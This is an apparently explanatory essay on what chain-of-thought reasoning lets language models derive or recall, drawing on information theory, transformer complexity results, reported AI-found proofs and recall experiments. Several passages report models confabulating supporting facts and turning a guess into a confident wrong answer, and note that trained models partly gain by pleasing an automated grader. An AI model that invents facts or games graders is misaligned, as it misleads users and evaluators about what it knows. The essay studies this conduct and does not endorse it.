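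A model's chain of thought can serve as t. Here, V is the set of answers the model could give immediately from the text in its context, and complexity theorists have studied the limits of this set. In the exam about factors, working through the divisions made information already in the prompt usable.

There is still a ceiling. Assume that V includes a predictor that gives each value of X its correct prior probability. With no data, this reasoner is then as well off as an ideal one. With data, it can't do better than an ideal one. Its gain is therefore at most the ideal reasoner's gain, and for any processing t that reaches X only through Y,

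I_V(t(Y)→X) ≤ I(X;t(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

The second step is the data processing inequality itself. Thinking can raise usable information towards I(X;Y) but not past it.

Xu and colleagues call their result a "violation of the data processing inequality" and write that computation can create usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use the same definition but write that processing violates nothing, since "it can only make existing information more usable". They agree on the formulas. The inequality is a theorem about I, and it remains true when I_V increases. Zhang and colleagues' wording is less likely to mislead, because "create" can suggest that decryption determines something the encrypted text did not.

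Zhang and colleagues also show how to estimate usable information in practice. They train a model to predict the answers with and without the input, and compare how well it does on new examples. In one test, the model T5-base had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The full sentences gave it 0.97 bits of usable information. The words shared by both sentences gave it 0.29 bits on their own, although they should hardly matter.

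### Pseudorandom numbers and one-way functions

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from some data and what remains noise to that observer. Suppose that the observer has to describe data X in as few bits as possible, in two parts. The first part is a program P that gives probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit T. The second part is a code for the actual data, which is shorter when P gave those data a high probability. Let P\* be the program that makes the average total,

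|P| + E\[log₂(1/P(X))],

as small as possible, where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The average length of the second part, H_T(X) = E\[log₂(1/P\*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy.

A string of n fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is very short and treats all strings as equally likely. A string that is either 010101… or 101010… has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Data with a lot of learnable structure have high epiplexity because they need a long program.

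Under these definitions, a fixed calculation can increase information for some observers. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, so that no polynomial-time test can tell the string from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage ε. The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy is at most k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy lies between n − 2 − nε and n + c, where c is a constant. If such an observer could compress the string much further, the compression program would be a test that tells it from coin tosses. For example, a 256-bit seed could produce a million bits that look almost entirely random to every such observer.

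This disproves the idea that a deterministic process can never increase information for a limited observer. But entropy measures uncertainty, and an observer learns nothing from a string that looks like noise to it. The same theorem shows that the string's epiplexity is close to a constant. Anything a reasoner could learn from computed data would have to appear as epiplexity, and the proofs about epiplexity are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove only that for some kinds of data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and their proof doesn't produce an example.

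Better evidence for structure comes from an experiment in which researchers took random rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated them 48 times with a rule that sets each cell from its own value and its two neighbours'. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. An ideal reasoner who knows the rule could predict it with certainty. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted well and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the last row were random. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Equally short programs, run for the same number of steps, can therefore produce trivial patterns, apparent noise or a great deal of structure to learn.

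A function and its inverse can also differ in cost, as multiplication and factoring do. A function is one-way if it is easy to compute but no polynomial-time method can reverse it more than a negligible fraction of the time. Let X be a random string of n bits and let Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that only rearranges the set of such strings. For Shannon, the order in which someone learns them makes no difference:

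H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y) = n.

For a polynomial-time observer, the total is larger when Y comes first, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the gap grows faster than log n. Such an observer can compute Y from X but is still uncertain about X when given Y. The usable information that Xu and colleagues define is asymmetric in the same way.

In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that listed either the moves and then the final position, or the position and then the moves. The records with the position first were harder to predict, but the models also learned more structure from them. The difference disappeared when the models were trained with little computation.

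The theorems about pseudorandom generators and one-way functions depend on these existing, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The security of RSA is a further assumption. The example with two coins and the ceiling on usable information need no such assumptions. The experiment with rows of cells doesn't either, but it shows only that particular models failed to predict rule 30, and a fast method of predicting it may exist. Finzi and colleagues think that smaller differences in computing power also matter, such as the extra steps that a chain of thought allows, but their proofs do not cover these.

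### Whether the information comes in with the method

In a blog post, Nottingham accepts the facts behind these examples but thinks they miss the point, because information "sneaks into the equation" when someone chooses the processing function. For instance, one published counterexample to the inequality takes data from a distribution with an unknown mean and subtracts the true mean from each number, which an observer who doesn't know the mean can't do. Similarly, a codebreaker who tries every key has to recognise the one output that is in English. Nottingham, who stresses having no training in the field, adds that "Every processing function must be learned", usually from far more data than anyone later applies it to.

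The objection is correct about the unknown mean. Subtracting the true mean uses a fact that the data don't determine, so the inequality doesn't apply. An extreme case is a function that ignores its input and prints "6,997 and 7,919", where all the information comes from the choice of function.

It is also correct about learned representations, the internal codes that a language model computes from a sentence. Training on a large amount of text can make these much easier to use than the sentence itself. But this doesn't violate the inequality if the evidence includes the model's weights as well as the prompt.

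Recognising plain text also takes outside knowledge in many ciphers, because only someone who knows the language can tell that a wrong key has produced gibberish. Xu and colleagues' example, RSA, is different because its public key contains a number to factor. A codebreaker can confirm the factors by multiplying them, then compute the original text, and needs English only to understand it.

Factoring is the clearest exception to Nottingham's general claim. A program of a few lines can factor any number by trial division. Its author can write it before an examiner picks the number, and it is too short to store the factors of every number, so it carries no information about the answer.

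A universal search program can find a number's factors without having learned about division, which Nottingham might say the author had to learn first. It goes through all possible programs, shortest first, and runs them in turns, so that every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever one of them prints two whole numbers greater than 1, the search multiplies them and stops if the product is right. One of the programs is trial division, and others are faster. The search only has to be able to check an answer; it needs no data about the factors and no knowledge of how to find them.

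The search is very slow. In its usual form, it gives a program of 100 bits about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the running time, so it takes some 10³⁰ times longer than that program would alone. Aaronson makes a similar point about mathematics, using an argument from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. A computer could look for a proof of n symbols by checking every string of that length, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. A reasoner that knows a good method can skip most of this search. So Nottingham is right that a real model's skill at deduction comes largely from its training data, but that skill saves computation and needn't contain the answer.

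The reply from universal search also depends on an exact check. A search for the factors of a number can stop when it finds two numbers whose product is that number. But no calculation can confirm who won an election held after the model's training ended, so a search through possible answers would have no test for when to stop.

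## What longer chains of reasoning let a model derive

A language model produces one token at a time rather than running through all possible programs, and its design limits how much it can compute before each token. That limit determines which answers need a chain of thought and how long the chain has to be.

### Serial steps and a shuffled deck

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and send the lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer gathers numbers from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then updates that position's list. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces the probabilities for the next token. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no extra layers. If a calculation needs a thousand steps that each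 depend on the one before, a model with 100 layers can't simply do them in order in a single pass.

Writing a token gets around this limit. When the model reads the token back, a result from its last layer enters at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform without a chain of thought, while writing T tokens raises that number to T.

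Take five cards in the order ABCDE and a list of swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, and finally 4 and 5. A model that writes down the new order after each swap produces

BACDE, BECDA, BEDCA, AEDCB, ADECB, ADEBC.

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap. Counting how often each swap occurs would not be enough, because the order matters. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order gives EACDB instead of BECDA. A coin that someone turns over many times is easier to track, because the result depends only on whether the number of turns is odd or even. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the coin problem, a single layer was enough.

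A model can take a shortcut with the deck too, by merging swaps 1 and 2 into one shuffle while it merges swaps 3 and 4 into another, then merging the results, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. A deep model might therefore follow a short list of swaps without writing anything, but longer lists need more rounds and the model's number of layers is fixed.

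### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute AND, OR or NOT. Circuits in TC⁰ also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length n, but the circuit's depth must stay the same for every n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It contains TC⁰ and is probably much larger, although *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists whether the two are equal as an open question.

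Their survey collects results about transformers that have a fixed number of layers and store each number in about log n bits. Many of the results on chains of thought come from Li and colleagues and from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
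| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that needs a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as following the deck; nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The limit on transformers that write no intermediate steps comes from simulating the transformer with a circuit. A shallow circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, using majority gates for the averages that attention computes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so stacking these circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth, which belongs to the class TC⁰. Nobody knows a TC⁰ circuit that tracks five cards through arbitrarily many swaps, though one exists for four cards, and theorists widely conjecture that none exists for five. If they are right, no single choice of weights lets a transformer track five cards through swap lists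 of every length without writing intermediate steps. This can be proved without the conjecture for transformers whose numbers have a fixed size, but those transformers can't even count exactly over long inputs.

A chain whose length is logarithmic in the input length adds little because there are so few possible chains. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten binary digits, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every digit is what the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved a slightly looser limit, could not name a concrete problem for which so short a chain would help.

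The proof that polynomially many tokens are enough for everything in P uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. It never stores the tape, so to find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there.

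Attention computes averages, so after i steps it yields x/i instead of the position x, and the same position has different values at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by scaling the four numbers (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to a vector of length 1. The scaling cancels i, and the inner product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the positions are equal. Conversely, a chain of polynomial length can't take a model outside P, because a computer can calculate each token in polynomial time.

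This construction uses an idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the positions it selects and ignores the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and the layers normalise their inputs in a slightly unusual way. The upper limits in the table don't depend on these conditions. In a related result, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer using numbers of fixed size can carry out any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, provided that the lists of numbers inside the model get longer as the input does.

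### How many tokens a task needs

Polynomial length can still be far too long in practice, so it would be useful to know the shortest chain that suffices for a given task. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) derive lower bounds on this length by assuming that transformers have a bottleneck. In their model, wherever the text is split in two, the transformer produces each token under the same limit: the later part can draw on the earlier part only through a summary of *a* bits and the contents of *b* individual tokens. Neither *a* nor *b* grows with the length of the text.

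The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more than 2ᵃ possible beginnings, two of them must share a summary. If the *b* tokens the transformer attends to are also the same in both, it gives the same answer for both whenever they have the same ending. One of those answers is wrong if the ending makes the correct answers differ. Tomlinson and colleagues construct inputs for which this happens at every step of the reasoning, unless the number of written tokens grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

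They prove this for three tasks. The first is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. The second is to find two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of some fixed number. The third is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, where the chain must grow with the number of links. Other tasks need much shorter chains, or none. A model needs no chain to decide whether the number of ones is odd, because a one-bit summary is enough. Following a trail of pointers takes a chain as long as the trail, however long the rest of the text is.

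Tomlinson and colleagues' bound for counting ones assumes that only a fixed number of bits can cross the cut, while a count up to n takes about log₂ n bits. This assumption explains the apparent conflict with circuit theory, in which the task takes a single majority gate. A transformer with numbers of log n bits can do it in one pass by averaging. Their experiments give some support to the narrower channel. GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with input length on all three tasks, and the models they tested did substantially worse when the token budget was too small. But a model may write more than it has to, and they found that frontier models often use many more tokens than the bounds require, so the growth in tokens alone doesn't establish that the bottleneck exists.

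Some problems may require impractically long chains once the inputs are large. If P ≠ NP, chains of polynomial length cannot solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### Expressing an algorithm and learning it

The positive theorems show that some setting of the weights would work. Training has to find such a setting, and it may instead find one that works only on short inputs or familiar cases. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting the theorems with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

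Li and colleagues offer some evidence from small models trained on large amounts of artificial data. On shuffles, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, models with a chain of thought succeeded with only a few layers, while models without one needed many layers or failed entirely. However, the researchers chose the tasks and trained the models on suitable steps, whereas a model facing an open research problem has to find the steps itself.

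The model also has to avoid mistakes, and the theorems assume it makes none. If a model gets each swap right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a thousand swaps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.99% accuracy per swap, it does so 90% of the time. Longer chains therefore help only models that rarely make mistakes or that can detect the ones they make.

### Answers nobody had

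Results from the second half of 2026 show that real models can derive important things people did not already know, which the theorems leave open. One of these results is also about circuits, but ones that add and multiply numbers instead of combining true and false values.

A two-by-two table of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, and they differ only in that the determinant has minus signs in front of half of them. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, which is known as VP ≠ VNP. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture.

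In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that, by Anthropic's proof, the permanent of an n × n table takes at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications for large n, where c is some positive constant. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), which is smaller once log n exceeds (k/c)³. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's exponent as 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the exact cost is still unknown.

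According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic credits an internal version of Claude with finding the result, writing the 70-page paper and producing some 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Fortnow describes the proof as a split into two cases, using a variant of a tool from Volker Strassen. An argument about rank handles one case, and diagonalization, a technique he surveyed in 2000, handles the other. So the model could have learned many of its techniques from the literature, but not the proof itself. Fortnow adds that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, so the theorems about transformers still depend on conjectures.

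People contributed more in other cases. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links that connects a whole network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", after which they verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits Levent Alpöge with getting Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person who picks the problem and directs the work can save a model a lot of searching without knowing the answer.

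The computation can be enormous. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. More thinking also doesn't always succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

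Lean is used to catch errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) states that about 45% of those manuscripts came with Lean code, and that OpenAI has had to retract three of the others because of a sign error. The post also warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because they need to know which statement it proves. Like any proof checker, Lean adds no facts about the world. But a model with access to it can try many versions of a step until one passes, so the finished proof is weaker evidence about unaided reasoning.

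Such proofs can be very informative to people who can't see all the consequences of the axioms. Strassen showed in the late 1960s that multiplying two n × n matrices takes fewer than n³ steps, and researchers have since looked for the lowest possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% after AI refuted a related conjecture, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

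AI has proved lower bounds as well as found counterexamples. VP ≠ VNP and half of the result on matrix multiplication are lower bounds, which show that no method can do better. A machine can search for a counterexample by trying cases, and may find a faster method that way, but it can't rule out all the methods nobody has tried. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP.

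Derivation can also answer questions in physics. Suppose a physicist gives a model an unpublished calculation that would take an expert a day. If the model gets it right, it probably didn't just remember the answer, but the physicist can't tell from the answer alone whether it wrote out the algebra or ran code. Using code only to calculate would save the model effort but add no information about nature that the problem left out.

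### General relativity from what physicists knew in 1911

A calculation of this kind starts from a well-defined problem, but when someone tries to discover a law of nature, the evidence may fit several possible laws. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this kind of discovery by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal describes the proposal in *"It's Soon"* (2026).

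Much of the task of discovering general relativity is derivation. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, precise evidence that all bodies fall at the same rate, and the mathematics of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives that figure without adjustable constants, and a model that had found the equations could calculate it from data already in its training set.

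That would be good evidence for the theory, but not proof. Many astronomers at the time attributed Mercury's motion to unseen matter near the Sun. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory in which all bodies also fall alike but the Sun doesn't bend starlight. His theory predicts the wrong motion for Mercury, which a model could count against it, though unseen matter might have made up the difference. In 1911 Einstein himself predicted only about half the bending that his finished theory implies. Astronomers needed the eclipse of 1919 to test these predictions. General relativity also permits an additional term, the cosmological constant, and the evidence available in 1911 was far too imprecise to fix its value. Astronomers measured it in the 1990s using distant supernovae.

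A model could therefore pass the test by writing down the right equations and still have no good reason to be sure of them. The examiners would also have to avoid giving hints in the prompt. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime gives away the central idea, and even asking for a replacement for Newton's theory reveals that it needs replacing. A failure would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might have learned too little physics or too little about how to reason.

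## What thinking recovers from a model's memory

A model can't work out where Oasis played their first gig by logic alone. Either its weights store the fact, or it has to infer or guess the answer from related facts. So it is surprising that thinking helps with such questions at all, and the published experiments seem at first to disagree about whether it does.

### Storing a fact and knowing it

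Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on ten questions about each, sampling eight answers per question. Two of the questions test whether a model encodes, or stores, the fact. One is the sentence-completion test described earlier, and the other gives the same passage and asks directly for the missing name. A model passes if, with thinking turned off, it answers either question correctly more than half the time.

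It is harder to count as knowing the fact. Four more questions leave out the passage, and the model must get more than half of its answers right on every one of them. Two run in the same direction as the text, such as asking which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three members of Friends Again. Two run in reverse, asking which band Bobby Paterson formed with those three. (The last four questions are multiple-choice versions.) The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

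| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results. With thinking, they still fail to recall 11–12%.

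Recall is worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls only 63.3% of the obscure ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also do worse on reverse questions, but not when they are multiple-choice, so models can often recognise a name they can't produce.

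Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once with a long, helpful passage, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four bare questions. If a model always names the bassist but can't name the band, that counts as a recall failure, although many people would say the model knows the fact.

The high rate of encoding may also not extend far beyond Wikipedia. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested models on scholarly references and found that recall improves with model size and with how common the topic is in the training data. The paper attributes the failures to limited storage capacity, so models may not have stored the obscure references at all.

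In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts a model encodes but can't recall directly. It recovers far fewer of the facts a model doesn't encode. Calderon and colleagues give that share as 5–20% in their main text and 5–15% in a chart's caption. Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raises Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for obscure facts and 11 points for popular ones.

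When models trained to think do so, they become more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. This suggests that thinking does more than vary their answers, which could also make a right one turn up more often. Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right nearly every time. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the models also differ in size and in other ways.

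### Filler text and related facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations for why thinking might help with a question that has no steps to work through. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can answer with thinking on or off.

The first is that extra tokens provide extra computation, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, which has questions such as who wrote a given book, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up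 to about 2,048 tokens, then performance declined.

Repeated filler gives the model's layers more positions at which to process the question in parallel, and the model can draw on all of them when it answers. But the filler is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry results back to the first layer the way writing down each new order of a shuffled deck does.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that had no reinforcement learning for chains of thought. When Kimi K2 had to recall two facts and add them, 50 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. The tokens helped only when they came after the question, as expected, since a model processes any tokens before the question without access to it.

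Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues' second explanation, which they call factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. To test it, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did considerably better than with filler of the same length.

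For example, with thinking off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given the list without the tenth king's entry. When given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

The filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and these might have served as hints. A stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer made the gain smaller, but the facts still worked better than filler. The model generates the list of facts from its own weights and the question, so the list adds no information in Shannon's sense. It makes existing information usable, as decryption does.

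In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such linking facts for a second model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% when it answered directly, 38.6% when prompted to write follow-up questions for itself, and 40.9% with the added facts. The second model was frozen, so the added text must account for the improvement over answering directly. But that text could include the answer, so this is weaker evidence for priming than the experiment with the filtered lists.

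### Invented facts

When a model primes itself by recalling related facts, false ones can also mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

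Hard questions could explain much of this difference, because they make both invented facts and wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore also compared chains for the same question. Those with false statements still did worse, but the gap was much smaller. Across questions, a line fitted to the success rates of chains with and without false statements had a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two rates rise equally. Random error in the success rates, some of which rest on as few as ten chains, would also flatten such a line. The researchers didn't insert false facts to test their effect, so the evidence that invented facts cause wrong answers is weaker than the evidence that recalled facts help.

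They also estimated how much a system could gain by choosing among chains of thought. A randomly chosen chain gave the right answer on SimpleQA-Verified 27.9% of the time. Choosing only chains that state some facts raised this to 30.2%, and choosing only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. The last step relied on web search, which supplies external information, but most of the gain came before that step.

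### When more thinking stops helping

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) seem to contradict all this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They had 14 reasoning models answer factual questions without tools, and let them think for longer and longer. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

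Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, rose by more than 15 points as its thinking grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Most of the models were told to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, and longer thinking mainly changed how often they did so. Of the new mistakes that gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA at high effort, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer mistakes when it thought for longer, but in 93% of the cases where a mistake disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

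A chain of thought can turn a tentative guess into a confident error. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first writes that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then makes up supporting details and ends up "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong.

The apparent contradiction comes largely from the comparison being made. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare a little thinking with a lot, while the experiments on recall compare thinking with none. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues make the second comparison too, using short thinking. On SimpleQA, they found:

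| Model | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of only 477 thinking tokens, and further thinking added little. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a similar pattern in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.2% to 60.1%. Telling the model to "think step-by-step" when it was already thinking added only 1.1 points. More effort can even lower scores when the facts are in the prompt. On *MemoReason* (2026), which asks models to reason about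 a given text, the same model scored 90.8% at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high.

The studies also measure different things. Gekhman and colleagues mainly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. A model that gives the right answer 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If thinking raised the 2% to 4%, pass@100 would rise to 98%, but a user who asks once would hardly notice. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

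A user with 100 different answers still has to find the right one, and voting can't pick it out if it appears only twice. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of up to 15 answers, accuracy barely changed for most models. Mistakes fell, but mainly because the majority answer was more often "I don't know".

A high pass@k doesn't prove a model stores a fact, either. A model that guesses at random among 50 possible years also has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%. This is why Gekhman and colleagues chose EntityQuestions topics with very many possible answers, such as the names of authors and spouses.

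### What the inequality explains

Zhao and colleagues explain their results with the data processing inequality. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no general pattern reveals. If there are m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then however long it thinks,

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

For a birthday with 365 possible dates, log₂ m is about 8.5, so a model with no information about the date must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. If the weights fully determine the date, I is also about 8.5 and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound allows any error rate.

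The theorem therefore limits how much thinking can help with facts a model lacks, but not with facts it has stored and failed to recall. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction between models that lack information and models that fail to use what they have. When a model's accuracy stops rising, accuracy alone can't show which of these is the reason.

### Training a model to recall

Another way to reach stored facts is to train the model to recall them. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their models answered without thinking and received a reward for each correct answer. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in this training.

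The training raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Voting among 32 answers from the model before this training improved accuracy only slightly. Prompting that model to reason step by step helped more, but inconsistently and always less than the training did.

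Some of the improvement probably comes from answers that are easier to grade. In samples of 100 answers from before and after training, the grading model accepted 45 from before and 59 from after, a gain of 14 points. Human graders accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. Ma and Hewitt saw a similar difference when they used reinforcement learning to improve a model's thinking about trivia. The model's score on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points when answers had to match exactly, but by only 9.9 when another model first picked the answer out of the response.

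In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the trained models mostly learned to give answers that they had previously given only occasionally. Among questions that a model at first got wrong, the trained model answered about 52% correctly when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, and 6–13% when it had never appeared. Even the answers that had never appeared may have been in the model before training, since an answer with a 1% chance per sample fails to appear in 128 samples about 28% of the time.

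With 256 samples, the untrained model nearly caught up with the trained one. By contrast, in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the advantage of thinking often grew with the number of samples. So thinking seems to help a model reach some answers it would almost never give directly, while this kind of training mainly makes the model reliably give answers it used to give only occasionally. Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability is a separate dispute.

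Training models to recall facts also has limits. None of the three models that Yang and colleagues trained improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, where they started at about 4–5%. Reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward, and these models gave very few. Ma and Hewitt's training likewise raised their model's SimpleQA score by only 0.6 points. The model's average thinking length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and its thinking didn't look consistently better. Often it just mentioned the right answer sooner.

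### Right answers to facts a model does not store

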